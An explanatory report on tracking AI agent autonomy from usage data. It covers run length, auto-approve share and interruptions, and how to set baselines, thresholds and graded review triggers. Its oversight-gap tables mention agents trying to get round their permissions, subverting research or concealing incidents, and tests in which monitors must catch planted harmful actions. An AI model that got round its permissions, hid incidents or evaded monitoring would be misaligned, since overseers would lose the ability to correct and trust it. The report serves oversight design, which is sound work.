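# Setting baselines and review triggers for trends in AI autonomy

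## What is measured when AI autonomy is tracked

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can run code, edit files, call other software and send messages. Agents' independence varies a great deal in practice, since some users approve every command before it runs, while others hand over a whole task and come back an hour later. Companies that sell agents can measure these differences from their usage records, and some of these measurements are now public. A developer can also use them for safety, by deciding in advance how much a measure must change to trigger a review. The review is a time-limited inquiry into why the measure changed and whether the safeguards still suffice, and it ends in a recorded decision. Such a rule needs a measure, a baseline and a threshold for how large a change matters. It also depends on what the measure actually captures,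 which can't be reliably inferred from its name.

The first difficulty in tracking autonomy is that sources define it differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes it as an agent's ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, which makes it sound like a trait of the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from capability, and sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could therefore sit at any of the five levels. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes autonomy as a setting of the harness, the software that gives a model tools and determines when it must stop for permission. An operator can adjust that setting for each task and tool.

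*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the broadest account. It describes the autonomy that agents exercise as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by stopping to ask when it is unsure, the user by approving or interrupting, and the product through its default settings. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in AI-assisted code editors, reports that developers actively managed the AI's autonomy, constraining it in some places and delegating in others. Autonomy in this sense is a property of a deployment, so a measure of it can change when the model has not, and anyone investigating the change has to examine the users and the product's settings as well as the model.

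### The indicators

An autonomy indicator is a number computed from product or usage data that tracks how independently an AI system works. The broadest is the delegated-usage share, which is the share of conversations, sessions or work in which a person hands the AI a whole task instead of working through it with the AI. This share depends heavily on the channel. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that collaborative patterns made up just over half of conversations in its chat product, while automated use dominated in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The share can also be measured over work instead of conversations. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated 26% of its own AI research as led by Claude in August 2026.

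Unattended run length is the time an agent works between one human input and the next stop. Anthropic calls it turn duration. The agent may stop because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. Anyone measuring run length must decide which time to count. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas*, which estimates response times from recorded agent traces, counts time spent waiting for tools but not time spent waiting for a person. Under that convention, a twenty-minute test suite adds twenty minutes to the run length, even though the model is idle while it runs.

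The auto-approve share is the share of sessions in which the agent may act without a person approving each action. It measures permission, so a session counts even if the agent did nothing that warranted review. Interruptions, usually given as a share of turns, measure how often a person breaks in while the agent is working. Human interventions per session measure how often a person steps in during a whole session. These two measures show how much people supervise the agent rather than how much latitude they have given it.

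### Usage measures and capability tests

None of these indicators shows what a model can do. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of the user, from capability, the degree to which it performs well on benchmarks. The compendium adds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a developer's "autonomy evaluation" may contain no information about how people use the product.

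The best-known capability measure of this kind is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. This was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and "at least" 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic put the 99.9th percentile of turn duration in its coding agent at about 42 minutes. These figures are not directly comparable, because METR's hours are the time a person would need, whereas the 42 minutes are elapsed machine time. A model that finished a five-hour job in twenty minutes would score high on time horizon but low on turn duration. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences.

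Anthropic accepts that the two are not directly comparable but still concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. The comparison with METR is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it is plausible on other grounds. If it is even roughly right, it is the main reason to track usage, because autonomy could rise for months through changes in habits and settings, and capability tests run before each release would not detect it. Steady usage, however, is no evidence of what a model could do if someone removed its restrictions.

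Some measures fall between the two. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines TCR@k, the proportion of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes with no more than k human interventions per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) ÷ (all tasks in the set)

At k = 0 the agent must complete tasks without human help, while with k unlimited the measure becomes an ordinary capability score. A companion measure, HITL ("human in the loop") load, is the total number of interventions on the tasks completed. Because the tasks stay fixed and the method assumes that a human would approve the agent's calls, a change in either number comes from the agent and not from a shift in who is using it. This is an advantage over live data, but the method doesn't show what actual users approve. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent by inspecting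 the code that orchestrates it, without running the agent.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

The study Anthropic published on 18 February 2026 remains the fullest public source of usage figures. It draws on two datasets. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from Anthropic's public API. The sample spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next, so it sees isolated actions rather than whole pieces of work. The second dataset comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Here Anthropic can follow sessions from beginning to end, but the data covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Privacy constraints prevent the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude classified it wherever a figure required judgement, such as how complex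 a task was.

Whether Claude Code turns appear to be getting longer depends on the percentile tracked. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled as a seven-day rolling average, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat from mid-January.

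The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the whole cause, since each launch should then have produced a jump. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may need weeks to learn how far they can trust a new model, and the effect of a gain in capability would then also appear gradually. Anthropic offers two guesses about the later decline. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, which may have made the sessions more varied, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly bounded work. Either change would lower the indicator even if no established user had become more cautious.

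Run length has further defects as a proxy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, so run length falls even though the person has delegated just as much. The effect can be large, since Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 generates output 2.5 times faster than normal. Subagents, which work on parts of a task at the same time, also shorten runs while increasing the amount of work done without a person. More ambitious tasks lengthen runs. The chart shows only the net result, so autonomy could be growing even when the line is flat.

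Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may only reflect users getting round to changing the setting. Some may also reflect who the heaviest users were. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication must have averaged about five a day. These users are not typical and may have been inclined to delegate from the start. The curve therefore compares light users with very heavy ones as well as tracking any growth in trust.

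The overall share of sessions with auto-approval also depends on the mix of users. Suppose newcomers auto-approve in 20% of sessions and veterans in 40%, and each group accounts for half of all sessions. The overall share is then 30%. If the number of newcomer sessions triples, the share falls to 25%, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic reconciles this with the trend in approvals by arguing that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. A rising interruption rate could therefore set off a review trigger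 because users are supervising attentively or because the agent is going wrong more often, and only the reasons for the interruptions can distinguish the two. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. Together, these changes suggest a benign explanation, that people stepped in less because they needed to less. The fall in interventions alone would not have established this. But Anthropic employees are an unusual population, and the number of interventions per session also falls if people break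 their work into shorter sessions.

The API sample covers uses beyond coding, but Anthropic has limited visibility into them. Some 73% of tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on minimal ones (87%). Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds on what the transcripts contain. But a customer may review the agent's work in a system Anthropic never sees, so an agent that appears unsupervised may have more supervision than the transcripts show. Anthropic also cannot always distinguish real activity from tests, and several of the highest-risk groups of actions appear to be security evaluations.

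### Later figures

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to log in public. In its Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The difference between this and Anthropic's 45 minutes should not be read as growth, because the samples differ. *SWE-chat* covers early adopters of one logging tool, about 16% of all its sessions come from that tool's own code repository, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely may be missing. The medians also differ by a factor of two, so a threshold set using one population would trigger reviews at the wrong times in the other.

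The two sources also disagree about whether the agent or the user stops the other more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with questions from the agent in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 4.5%. Part of the gap may come from how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to a dedicated question tool, and a count of such calls would miss questions that the agent writes as ordinary text. They also found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, mostly by correcting the agent once its turn had ended. Together with interruptions, this came to 50.2%, so a count of interruptions alone would miss nine tenths of that steering.

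Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) reports measures that do not depend on time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to around 10 actions by Claude on average, with about five for novices at a task and 12 for experts. Actions per prompt do not shrink when a model gets faster, so they are a useful complement to run length. However, the analysis excludes non-interactive use, where no person is in the session, and Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. The February run-length series excludes it too. For safety purposes this is probably the most serious gap, because the least supervised work is not measured.

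The auto-approve share has a different problem, because changes to default settings affect it. Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most individual and team plans to auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), as updated on 22 October, the default extends to most of Anthropic's other apps from the following week. At those dates, the auto-approve share will jump if it counts auto mode and drop if it doesn't, even though users haven't decided anything.

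Manual approval was never a clear-cut category either. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt. When a prompt did appear, users approved it 97% of the time. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers caught it in 13.6% of cases. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The exact rates deserve some caution because Anthropic was using these results to defend a product decision, and people in a test environment have less to lose than people working on their own code. The direction is less doubtful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same "approval fatigue",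 and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes more generally that where approvals are a formality, actual autonomy is higher than the configuration indicates. It proposes measuring how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice faulty ones planted by a tester. Without any of these measures, a developer that tracks the auto-approve share will know how many people are in a position to stop an action but not whether they ever do so.

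### From an indicator to a trigger

An indicator requires action only when it is part of a trigger, which is a rule that also specifies a baseline, a threshold and an action. The baseline is the reference value or period with which the developer compares the indicator. The threshold is the value of the indicator, or of its change, at which the action is required. The rule should define the indicator precisely, including the percentile, the population and the treatment of product defaults, since each of these can by itself create or hide a change in the indicator.

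Triggers come in three types, depending on what the threshold applies to. An absolute trigger fires when the indicator reaches a fixed level, and the baseline is used only to choose that level. A rate-of-change trigger fires when the indicator moves too far within a set period. A version-comparison trigger fires when a new release differs too much from an earlier one. The table applies each type to Anthropic's published 99.9th percentile of run length. The thresholds are invented, and every trigger opens a review.

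| Type | Baseline | Invented threshold | Result on the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Late September 2025, under 25 minutes, used to choose the level | 40 minutes | Fires by early January 2026, when the figure exceeds 45 minutes |
| Rate of change | The value 90 days earlier | A rise of 50% | Fires by early January 2026, after a rise of more than 80% in about 100 days |
| Version comparison | The same figure for the previous release | A rise of 20% | Unknown, because the study gives no figures by release |

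The missing result in the last row matters because Anthropic describes the increase as smooth across releases. Comparisons between neighbouring versions are worst at detecting a smooth increase, because every step can stay under 20% while the total nearly doubles.

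## Deciding what a trigger should start and how many false alarms to accept

The review that a trigger starts should check whether the oversight, testing and safeguards around a product still fit the way people use it. Suppose a developer tested its agent before release on half-hour tasks, with a person approving every shell command. If many users now let the agent run for an hour without approvals, the tests no longer cover that use and the approval step no longer protects them. If runs have lengthened only because users' test suites are slower, nothing needs to change. The indicator could look the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide in advance what would count as a real problem.

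### The oversight gap

A usable definition comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and they focus on the difference between two amounts of it:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

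They distinguish both amounts from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools a company could use. A company with ample capacity may still skip oversight because of cost, time pressure or negligence.

The subtraction is figurative, since neither amount has a unit. Chan and colleagues track changes in the oversight needed rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much productivity to give up for assurance. Reviewers can likewise check whether the need for oversight has grown more than the supply since the baseline.

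The paper is about AI doing AI research inside companies, but most of its mechanisms apply to products too. The need for oversight grows if agents produce more work per hour, make more errors or take more consequential actions. The oversight achieved falls if people lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot mistakes, or give instructions and stop watching. Automation can also narrow the gap between the two, because agents leave detailed logs, developers can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept, and a more reliable model needs less checking. A rise in autonomy therefore doesn't by itself show whether the gap has widened or narrowed. Anthropic's staff, for example, intervened less while results improved, so the gap may not have widened.

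Ten of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose relate to oversight. The right-hand column of the table extends them from research to products, which the paper does not do.

| Metric for AI research | What it tracks | Possible counterpart for a product |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone compared with human–AI teams | Oversight needed | Whether users' corrections still improve the agent's results |
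| Tests of whether oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage | Capacity | Share of planted harmful actions that monitoring catches |
| Misalignment evaluations | Oversight needed | The same evaluations at the permissions and run lengths users choose |
| Staff surveys | Capacity | Surveys on how far AI helps users check the agent's work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Needed and achieved | Share of actions with serious effects, and who checked them |
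| Researchers' time allocation | Oversight achieved | Time users spend reading the agent's output |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Needed and achieved | Defects that surface later in reviewed and unreviewed work |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight needed | Attempts by the agent to get round its permissions |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Capacity and achieved | Safety staff per million sessions |
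| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Oversight needed | Actions that the default settings allow without approval |

Defect rates come closest to measuring the gap, but they are hard to collect because someone has to label the AI's share of the work and decide what counts as a defect. Permission lists are easier to compile, but they may not match practice and don't show how reliable the AI is. Incident counts miss whatever an agent conceals. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together, and they would be particularly concerned if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while defects were rising.

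They also warn that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time left to intervene when a worrying trend appears. Autonomy indicators lag too, since they record delegation that has already happened, but a developer can read them within days, whereas defects may take months to surface. It makes sense to use autonomy indicators as the alarm and the slower metrics as evidence in the review.

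### Whether rising autonomy is a concern at all

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people increase as users give up more control. Their five levels of agent range from a model whose output doesn't affect the program's next step to one that writes and runs new code. They examine how 14 values fare across these levels. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, but for other values, such as assistance and efficiency, the benefits can grow too. They oppose only full autonomy, where a system can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and consider semi-autonomous systems a better balance of risk and benefit. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) draws on this analysis and adds, from earlier work, that people's sense of agency declines as systems become more autonomous.

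Mitchell and colleagues make a conceptual argument based on industry surveys, case studies, news articles and product marketing. They did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy, so their argument makes the direction of the effect plausible but doesn't indicate its size. Their scale is also too coarse to show whether a rise from 25 to 45 minutes matters. A coding agent that writes and runs its own code is at or near the top level whether it works for one minute or an hour.

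Anthropic is less worried by its own usage data, and takes the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since such a rule would slow down its product. The conclusion is still reasonable, because testers in its later experiment missed most of the dangerous commands placed in their permission prompts even though every action needed their approval.

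The claim about active monitoring is weaker. Even experienced users leave most turns uninterrupted, and in those turns a user who is watching closely looks the same in the data as one who has left the room. Anthropic also concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API, so findings about Claude Code may not apply to many of the other calls.

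Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar API actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are weak evidence against Mitchell and colleagues, because people probably delegate most where mistakes do little harm. The scores don't show how the risk from a medical-records agent would change if its users stopped watching it. They do suggest that the same rise in an indicator could be trivial in one kind of work and serious in another, so a review should start by breaking the rise down by task.

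The two sides disagree more about restrictions than about monitoring. Anthropic itself recommends that developers invest in monitoring after release. A developer that accepts Anthropic's account of experienced users still has reason to check that it remains true.

### Why a duty to review differs from a limit on use

The main argument for having a trigger start a review, rather than a limit on use, is that autonomy indicators are poor proxies for risk. A review requires the developer to investigate, while a limit restricts the product as soon as the indicator reaches a set number, whatever the reason.

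*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, capability thresholds on what the model can do, and risk thresholds on how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, so the paper recommends using it only as an initial filter to identify models that need more scrutiny. An autonomy indicator has much the same strengths and weaknesses, so it should also serve as an initial filter. While risk estimates remain unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want even risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further in-depth evaluations.

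Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold with direct consequences gives a company reason to understate its risk estimates. An automatic limit on run length would create a similar incentive. The developer could make the agent stop every twenty minutes to ask a needless question, which would lower the indicator without any closer supervision. Triggering a review instead reduces this incentive, because a review is less burdensome than a restriction, but does not remove it.

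Firm limits are easier to defend when they apply to safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from SaferAI, adapts a method from older high-risk industries. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the mitigations work. The developer sets them in pairs, so if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. In the proposal's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A developer that can't reach the required control level must pause development.

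A hypothetical pair for autonomy might require monitoring to catch at least 90% of planted harmful actions if the auto-approve share exceeds 50%. The rise in autonomy would then only start a check of the monitoring, and users would face a restriction only if the monitoring missed the 90% target. This pair lacks the risk model that Campos and colleagues require to connect the two numbers to a tolerable level of harm. They acknowledge that such quantitative links are still hard to establish for capabilities, and the published usage figures, which don't measure harm, provide even less basis for them.

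### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an alarm reflects a real problem, L the loss that a review would avert if there is one, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the developer can expect an avoidable loss of p × L. With a review it pays c, whatever the result. The review is therefore worthwhile when

p × L > c

L is smaller than the total harm because reviews sometimes fail. If a problem would do damage equivalent to 1,000 working days and a review has a 60% chance of catching it in time, L is 600 days. L should include harm to users and third parties, since a developer that counted only its own losses would review too rarely.

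The value of p depends on how common problems are as well as on how good the trigger is. In the following example all the numbers are invented. A developer checks one indicator each quarter. In 5% of quarters there is a real problem, meaning that the oversight gap has widened enough for a safeguard to need changing. The trigger fires in 80% of those quarters and in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 quarters, the 50 with a problem produce 40 alarms and the 950 without one produce 95. So 40 of 135 alarms are real:

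p = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 30%

Under the rule, a review is worthwhile even when the trigger is wrong seven times out of ten, provided L is more than about 3.4 times c. If a formal review takes 30 working days, the averted loss must exceed about 100 working days, which is not much for a fault in a widely used product. A restriction that lost the developer and its users the equivalent of 3,000 working days would achieve nothing seven times out of ten, and would be justified only if the averted loss exceeded about 10,000 days.

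The trigger does not fire in 865 of the 1,000 quarters, and 10 of those (about 1.2%) contain a problem it missed. Holding a review in a quarter without an alarm therefore makes sense only if L is more than about 87 times c. The trigger is useful when L is between roughly 3.4 and 87 times c. If L is below that range, the developer should ignore the alarm, and if L is above it, the developer should hold a review every quarter.

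The 5% is the weakest number here because a developer would have little evidence for it. The next table uses the same invented detection and false-alarm rates but varies how common problems are.

| Quarters with a real problem | Real alarms per 1,000 quarters | False alarms per 1,000 quarters | Share of alarms that are real | Review pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 13.4 × c |
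| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 3.4 × c |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 1.5 × c |

Even if problems are five times rarer than assumed, the 30-day review is worth doing if the loss it averts exceeds about 400 working days. A large error in the estimate of p is therefore acceptable when a trigger starts a review that takes little working time, but not when it starts a restriction that takes up much more.

### How many false alarms to accept

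A developer that raises the threshold will get fewer false alarms but miss more problems. Suppose a higher threshold halves the false-alarm rate to 5% and lowers detection from 80% to 60%. Over 1,000 quarters, the trigger would then raise 30 real alarms and about 48 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 30% to 39%, but the trigger would miss 20 problems instead of 10. The lower threshold requires about 58 more reviews and finds 10 more problems, so it is the better choice whenever L is more than about 5.8 times c.

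Whether to lower a threshold depends on how the additional problems it would reveal compare with the additional alarms it would cause, so a high share of real alarms is not a good target in itself. Koessler and colleagues describe the same trade-off for risk thresholds. A company that worries more about missed harms sets a stricter threshold and accepts more false positives, while one that worries more about lost benefits and the cost of mitigation does the opposite.

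This calculation assumes that people conduct the fiftieth review as carefully as the first. Alarm fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as false alarms accumulate, makes that doubtful. The closest evidence is Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, in which testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Reviewers may also become less attentive, but probably not to the same degree, because a permission prompt takes seconds to answer and may appear dozens of times an hour, whereas a review alarm would reach a specialist a few times a year.

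The rule can account for reviewer fatigue by reducing L. If a series of false alarms halves the reviewers' chance of finding a real problem, it also halves the loss that a review averts. The original L must then be about 6.8 times c, rather than 3.4 times, for a review to be worthwhile. A false alarm therefore takes up reviewers' time and can also make later reviews less effective.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how often the developer checks. The quarterly trigger in the example fires about once every two years, too rarely to tire anyone. A weekly check with the same 10% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms a year, and a developer that watches several indicators would have more. To test whether reviewers are still paying attention, the developer can occasionally plant an alarm with a known problem behind it, much as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial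 Services* proposes planting faulty requests to test approvals. It can also record the cause of every false alarm and correct the indicator when a cause recurs. For instance, if faster models keep changing run length, the developer should adjust for speed before considering a higher threshold.

### Graded responses

Since most alarms are false and a formal review takes considerable work, it is usually better to start with a simpler check. Mitchell and colleagues recount an extreme case from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found that the alarm was false. Mitchell and colleagues use the episode to argue for human control, but it also illustrates the value of a quick independent check before anyone takes a disruptive or irreversible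 step.

Suppose an analyst first spends two days checking each alarm, and that this check clears 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 10% of the real ones. These numbers are invented too. Of the 135 alarms in the main example, 55 would still need formal review, 36 of them real and 19 false, so p rises from 30% to 65%. The total work falls from 4,050 working days to 1,920, but four more problems are missed. The preliminary check is worthwhile unless L exceeds about 530 days, which is the saving of 2,130 days divided by four. In areas where L could be higher than that, alarms should go straight to formal review.

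A hold on expansion, which leaves existing use alone but stops the developer from widening default permissions, adding customers at the highest level of autonomy or raising limits on run length, needs a separate calculation. The loss it averts is only the additional harm that expansion would cause before the review is finished. If 300 working days are lost to a hold and p is 65%, the hold must avert a loss of about 460 working days to be worthwhile. A hold will rarely avert that much when agents edit code that people can restore, but it may easily do so when agents make payments or delete records.

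The next table turns this into three responses. The deadlines are invented and would depend on the product.

| Response | Starts when | Owner and deadline | Evidence | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst check | The trigger fires | A named analyst; 5 working days | Changes in the user mix, product defaults, model speed and measurement; breakdown by task | Close with a recorded cause, correct the indicator, or open a formal review |
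| Formal review | The check finds no harmless explanation, or the work is high-stakes | The senior manager responsible for the risk; 30 working days | Defects by level of review, incidents, tests with planted harmful actions, coverage of pre-release tests | Keep the safeguards with written reasons, strengthen them, run new tests, or impose a hold |
| Hold on expansion | A safeguard falls below its required level, or likely harm cannot wait for the review | A senior executive, who notifies the board; starts at once and needs a new decision after 60 days | The failed test or the incident, and an estimate of the harm that delay would cause | Lift after a successful retest, extend, or restrict existing use |

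Assigning ownership of a risk needs particular care, because the people with the authority to hold back a product are often under pressure to expand it. Campos and colleagues propose that a senior manager own each risk and that a separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, challenge the owner's decisions without making them. They also call for a clear process for escalating urgent changes in risk and a continuously updated register that lists each risk's owner, indicators, safeguards and action plan. A trigger's result belongs in that register, even when the analyst closes the alarm.

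Published practice falls well short of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. The study assessed written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice, and criteria from industries with decades of experience are demanding. But vagueness is especially damaging to a commitment to review, because a review without a named owner, a deadline or a fixed set of outcomes can end without a decision.

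The possible outcomes should therefore be fixed before the alarm, when nobody has an interest in the answer. Koessler and colleagues argue for setting risk thresholds in advance for the same reason, since companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. "No change" must remain an option, because most alarms in the example are false. But the owner should have to state what caused the rise and which evidence shows that the safeguards still work. If the owner has not explained the rise by the deadline, the case should move up a level by default.

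## Choosing a baseline and keeping it comparable

An auto-approve share of 32% can look alarming or ordinary depending on the baseline. It would be 12 points above a launch share of 20%, but only two points above an average of 30% over the past three months, and a two-point rise would not set off most triggers. The developer therefore has to choose the baseline as carefully as the threshold and make sure that later figures still measure the same thing.

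### Four baselines

| Baseline | What it consists of | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use at launch | The run lengths, permissions and tasks for which the developer designed and tested the product | Use that the tests never covered, even in the first week | Any change that stays inside the intended range |
| Frozen period | Measured values from stated dates, which only a recorded decision can change | Slow drift as well as sudden jumps | Problems that already existed during the period |
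| Rolling window | The average of the most recent weeks or months, which moves forward with each new figure | Sudden jumps | Slow drift |
| Last reviewed release | Values for the last version that received a full review | Change since someone last judged the safeguards sufficient | Drift that several reviews have each accepted |

Intended use is the only one of the four baselines that needs no usage data. It also bears most directly on the oversight gap, because it records the use the safeguards were designed for. It has to include numbers, though, because no one can check a usage log against a phrase like "supervised coding assistance". A usable baseline might specify that 99% of turns should last under 30 minutes, that a person approves every shell command and that the agent has no access to payments.

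The last reviewed release has a similar advantage, since it marks the last time anyone checked the safeguards against actual use. But use can change without a release. The longest Claude Code turns grew smoothly across several model launches, so a developer that checks against this baseline only when it ships something new will notice such changes late. Drift that accumulates across releases is a problem for version comparisons.

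### How a rolling baseline absorbs slow drift

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auto-approve share has been steady at 20% and then starts to rise by one percentage point a month. Suppose also that the trigger fires when the share is at least five points above the baseline.

| Months of drift | Auto-approve share | Gap from a baseline frozen at 20% | Average of the previous three months | Gap from the rolling baseline |
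|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 3 points | 21% | 2 points |
| 6 | 26% | 6 points | 24% | 2 points |
| 12 | 32% | 12 points | 30% | 2 points |
| 24 | 44% | 24 points | 42% | 2 points |

With the frozen baseline, the trigger fires in the fifth month. With the rolling one it never fires, even though the share more than doubles in two years. The reason is that the average of the previous w months describes the situation (w + 1) ÷ 2 months ago, so under a steady rise of d points a month the gap settles at

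gap = d × (w + 1) ÷ 2

With a three-month window, the gap is only twice the monthly rise, so a five-point threshold would miss any steady rise slower than 2.5 points a month, or 30 points a year. A 12-month average would widen the gap to 6.5 points in this example, but it would still miss slower drift. Percentage thresholds make the problem worse. The two-point gap falls from 9.5% of the baseline in month 3 to 4.8% in month 24, so the trigger becomes less sensitive as autonomy grows.

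For example, the 99.9th percentile of Anthropic's published run lengths rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about 100 days, or roughly 0.2 minutes a day. If it had risen at a constant rate, it would never have been more than about 11% above its average over the previous 28 days. A trigger set at 20% above that average would not have fired, even though the figure nearly doubled.

Rolling baselines are still useful for sudden changes. If a new default setting lifts the share from 20% to 28% in one month, the gap from the three-month average is eight points and the trigger fires. If the share stays at 28%, the gap falls to 5.3 points the next month and 2.7 the month after. The trigger therefore stops firing after two months whether or not anyone has investigated, so the developer must not take this as a sign that the change is acceptable. A frozen baseline has the opposite fault, because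 the trigger keeps firing every month until someone decides what to do about the new level.

People can shift a baseline without any formula. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measured losses from there. Stocks had declined by the time the next generation began, so its baseline was lower, and the profession gradually got used to species disappearing. Staff at an AI developer turn over far faster than generations of scientists do. An analyst who arrives when 35% of sessions are auto-approved may see 38% as a small change, without knowing that the product was tested at 20%.

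The simplest protection is to measure drift against a frozen baseline and jumps against a rolling one, and to print the original launch figure beside every later value. When the two baselines disagree, the frozen one should take precedence, because a mistake from relying on it leads to an unnecessary review, whereas relying on the rolling one can hide a problem indefinitely.

### Adjusting for who is using the product

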